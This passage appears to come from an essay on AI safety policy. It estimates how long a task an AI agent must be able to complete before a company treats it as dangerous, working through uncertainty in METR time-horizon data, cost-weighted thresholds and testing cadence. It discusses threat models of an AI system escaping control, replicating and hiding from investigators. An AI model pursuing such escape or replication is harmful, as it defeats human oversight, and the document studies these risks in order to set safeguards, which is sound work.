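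The 5.7 is uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard method gave a 50% horizon ten times as long as the 80% horizon. A rough correction for errors in the human times reduced the ratio to six. A more serious dispute is over how to account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty, while hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the mix because it is fitted to every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

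The re-analysis's author conceded part of METR's point, and the tenfold figure is probably too high. But both definitions give the same result at 50% success, so a company can avoid this dispute by stating its threshold at that rate.

### Errors that could go either way

The table lists the remaining errors. A typical factor of two means the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The last column shows how much each error contributes to the overall uncertainty.

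| Source of error | Typical factor | Natural logarithm | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast these two researchers happened to be | 2.2 | 0.78 | 49% |
| Size of the gap between test work and real work | 1.8 | 0.59 | 28% |
| Choice of time unit | 1.5 | 0.41 | 14% |
| Failed attempts | 1.4 | 0.34 | 9% |

The first factor comes from METR, which found that 80% of timed attempts at a task fell within roughly three times its true length. Luck should partly even out over 500 hours, so a factor of 2.2 may be too high here. The second factor is a judgement, chosen to give the total gap a 90% chance of being between about 6 and 42, which is close to the range consistent with OpenAI's data.

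The time unit matters because the longest series of steps that the two researchers had to do in order could have taken as little as 250 hours, while one person who had to learn both specialities might have needed 750. The factor for failed attempts is based on ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. It could be too high or too low, because the company's records might leave out more or fewer failures than METR's timings do.

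Errors like these multiply a duration instead of adding hours to it, which makes logarithms the natural scale. If they are independent, they will partly offset one another, and the company can add them in quadrature, meaning that it squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.78^2 + 0.59^2 + 0.41^2 + 0.34^2} \approx 1.11$$

This corresponds to a typical factor of $e^{1.11}$, or about 3.0. For a 90% range, the company multiplies $\sigma$ by 1.645, which gives a factor of about 6.2. The threshold is then between 1,300 and 50,000 hours, or eight months to 25 years of full-time work.

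If the errors all went in the same direction, the typical factor would be 2.2 × 1.8 × 1.5 × 1.4, or 8.3, instead of 3.0. This could happen if one optimistic manager had supplied all the estimates.

The gap between test work and real work accounts for the whole difference between 1,000 and 8,000 hours, and it is the second largest source of spread. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will cross the entire 38-fold range of hours in about 19 months.

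### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption | Middle estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 8,000 hours | 1,300 to 50,000 |
| Real work is no harder than test work | 1,000 hours | 210 to 4,700 |
| Someone estimated the 500 hours instead of recording them | 8,000 hours | 920 to 70,000 |
| The 500 hours are an average over four teams | 8,000 hours | 1,900 to 34,000 |
| A 20% chance of success is already dangerous | 1,400 hours | 230 to 8,800 |
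| Only 80% success is dangerous | 45,000 hours | 7,300 to 280,000 |

In the second row, the low end falls to 210 hours, not far above a one-month threshold. Someone who thinks one month is about right for AI research could therefore defend it as a cautious figure for this project, if they also assume the gap doesn't exist or will soon close.

The third row uses METR's finding that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timing. So a timesheet is more accurate than an estimate, but by less than one might expect.

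Timing more teams reduces only part of the spread. Timing four teams cuts the first error from a factor of 2.2 to 1.5, and the gap between test and real work is then the largest source of spread. Hiring METR-style contractors to repeat the project four times, at 1,000 hours each and $150 an hour, would cost the company $600,000 and narrow the range from 38-fold to about 18-fold. The company would probably learn more by giving AI agents randomly chosen pieces of its real research.

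The range would be much wider for a larger team. For the six-person project described earlier, the choice of unit alone moved the figure from 200 to 3,000 hours. That would be the largest error, but the company could remove most of it by saying which unit it meant.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The success curve depends only on the ratio of project length to horizon. If the same kind of worker supplied both figures, a bias in the workers' speed multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.

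Suppose a system has a 500-hour horizon based on contractors' times, and contractors would need 1,000 hours for the company's project. The ratio of project time to horizon is two, so the curve predicts a 36% chance of success, ignoring the gap between test and real work. If the contractors were 50% slower at everything, the project would take them 1,500 hours and the horizon would be 750 hours, so the ratio would still be two.

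The bias doesn't cancel if insiders timed the project and newcomers timed the tests.

| Who timed the project | Project length | Horizon, in contractor hours | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 36% |
| Company staff | 500 hours | 500 hours | 50% |
| Students who are half as fast as contractors | 2,000 hours | 500 hours | 25% |

The correct prediction is 36%. Using staff times makes the system look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when giving an all-clear. Using the students' times is more dangerous because they make the project look harder than it is for the people who set METR's scale.

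The same rule applies to several other choices. If the company and METR both ignore failed attempts, most of the resulting bias cancels, provided people fail about as often on the project as on the tests. They can use either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, as long as both use the same one and the project and test times are about equally spread out. The effect of AI tools usually doesn't cancel. If people used newer tools on the project than on the tests, the project looks too short by comparison, by a factor of 1.8 if METR's pilot is typical.

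Matching the workers timed on the test tasks to those who would do the project can't remove the gap between test and real work, because that gap is in how the AI performs. It also can't remove a bias that grows with task length, because hardly any test tasks are as long as the project.

Random errors in estimated task lengths can also create a bias, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated. METR thinks this is probably true of most of its longest tasks. Its rough correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR warns against relying on the exact number. If longer horizons were overestimated by the same ratio, a system with a true horizon of 500 hours would have a published one of about 780.

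A company can make the same mistake when it picks a reference activity. Suppose its projects typically take 200 hours, and it searches its records for one that took 500. Some 500-hour projects are long by nature, but others are ordinary projects that went badly. If luck and real differences between projects contribute equally to the spread, the best estimate of how long the chosen project would normally take is the geometric mean of 200 and 500, or 316 hours. The company should therefore choose the project for its relevance to the danger, before looking at how long it took.

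### What each mistake costs

If the threshold is too low, the company treats a harmless system as dangerous. It pays for security it doesn't need and delays a useful model, and its staff may take the next alarm less seriously. If the threshold is too high, the company could release or keep using a system that can already cause severe harm, and it may not be able to undo that harm.

An all-clear should therefore use the low end of the range, while an alarm can use the high end. If a company based its all-clear on the middle estimate of 8,000 hours, the danger would begin below the threshold about half the time.

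How low to go depends on how the costs compare. Let $a$ be the cost of setting the threshold one doubling too low and $b$ the cost of setting it one doubling too high. If the costs grow in proportion to the number of doublings, the cheapest threshold on average is the one with a probability of

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

that the true danger level lies below it. At that point, raising the threshold slightly would add as much expected cost from missed danger as it would save in unnecessary safeguards.

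| Cost of too high relative to too low | Chance that the danger starts below the threshold | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 8,000 hours |
| 4 times | 20% | 3,100 hours |
| 19 times | 5% | 1,300 hours |
| 99 times | 1% | 600 hours |

Nobody knows these costs precisely, but the threshold isn't very sensitive to them. Raising the ratio between them from 19 to 99 only halves the threshold. The bottom row also depends on the tail of the distribution, where there is little evidence.

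Whether current systems are below such a threshold depends mostly on the gap between their performance on tests and on real research. Suppose a system has a measured horizon of 40 hours and a 20% chance of success is already dangerous. If the measurement is as noisy as the estimate Cotra cites for Claude Opus 4.6, it is typically off by a factor of about 1.9. The chance that the system is already over the threshold is then about 0.3% with the gap of eight and about 10% without it. A company that gives an all-clear based on the 0.3% figure is relying on its agents being worse at real research than at tests. It should check regularly that this is still true, because training could change it.

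### Margins in AI policies and other fields

AI companies have used explicit safety margins, but measured them in computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms. It set a larger, sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase.

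A company needs both those buffers, which allow for growth between tests, and the factor of 6.2 above, which allows for uncertainty about where the danger starts. If it tests every six months and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons will grow about 3.2-fold between tests, so the 1,300-hour threshold should trigger action at about 400 hours. With monthly tests, the figure would be nearly 1,100 hours, so a company can avoid an overly strict threshold with fairly little effort by testing often.

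Toxicologists have a similar problem when they set safe doses for people from experiments on animals. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose that did not harm animals by 100. Toxicologists later explained this as a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences between people. Multiplying the two factors allows for both errors being large at once. Adding their logarithms in quadrature would give a combined factor of about 26. The World Health Organization published a method in 2014 for combining these uncertainties probabilistically, but the factor of 100 remains common, partly because it is easy to apply.

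US rules for airliners use a much smaller margin, generally requiring the structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. This is reasonable because engineers understand the loads well and can test a real wing by bending it until it breaks. An evaluator can't find out when an AI system becomes able to escape by letting it escape, so a margin of 1.5 would be far too small for a duration threshold. The closest equivalent to the wing test is a safe imitation of the dangerous activity, such as AISI's simulated networks, and better imitations would justify smaller margins.

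### A range of thresholds

The evidence is too imprecise to support a single threshold, so a company could instead commit to different responses across the range. For the research project, it might begin testing agents on real research at 210 hours, the low end if there is no gap. At 1,300 hours, it could require full safeguards unless those tests showed that the system still failed.

The drawback is that this gives a company discretion, and under commercial pressure it could keep finding reasons to favour the high end. It should therefore publish how it will respond to each level before it has a model that reaches any of them.

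### Several reference activities

A company could also use more than one reference activity. If any one of them is enough to cause a particular kind of harm, the company should base the all-clear on the easiest one. Suppose three such activities each have a threshold with a 5% chance that the danger starts below it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one threshold is too high is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the company would have to lower the research project's threshold from 1,300 hours to about 760.

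The errors are only partly independent, because all three thresholds would rely on METR's timings. So the true chance is probably between 5% and 14%. Because the timings are shared, similar thresholds for three activities are also weaker confirmation than they seem.

If a route to harm requires every activity, the hardest one matters most. An escaped system that has to start a business and hide from investigators to survive would have a 25% chance of doing both if its chance at each were 50% and the two were independent.

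Different dangers need separate thresholds. The rough estimate for a multi-stage cyber operation was 36 to 186 person-hours, and the gap between test tasks and real work is probably smaller for cyber operations than for research. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, which is already inside that range. A 1,300-hour threshold based on a research project might be reasonable for AI research automation, but it would be much too high for rogue replication, since an escaped system could break into other people's computers without being able to do research.
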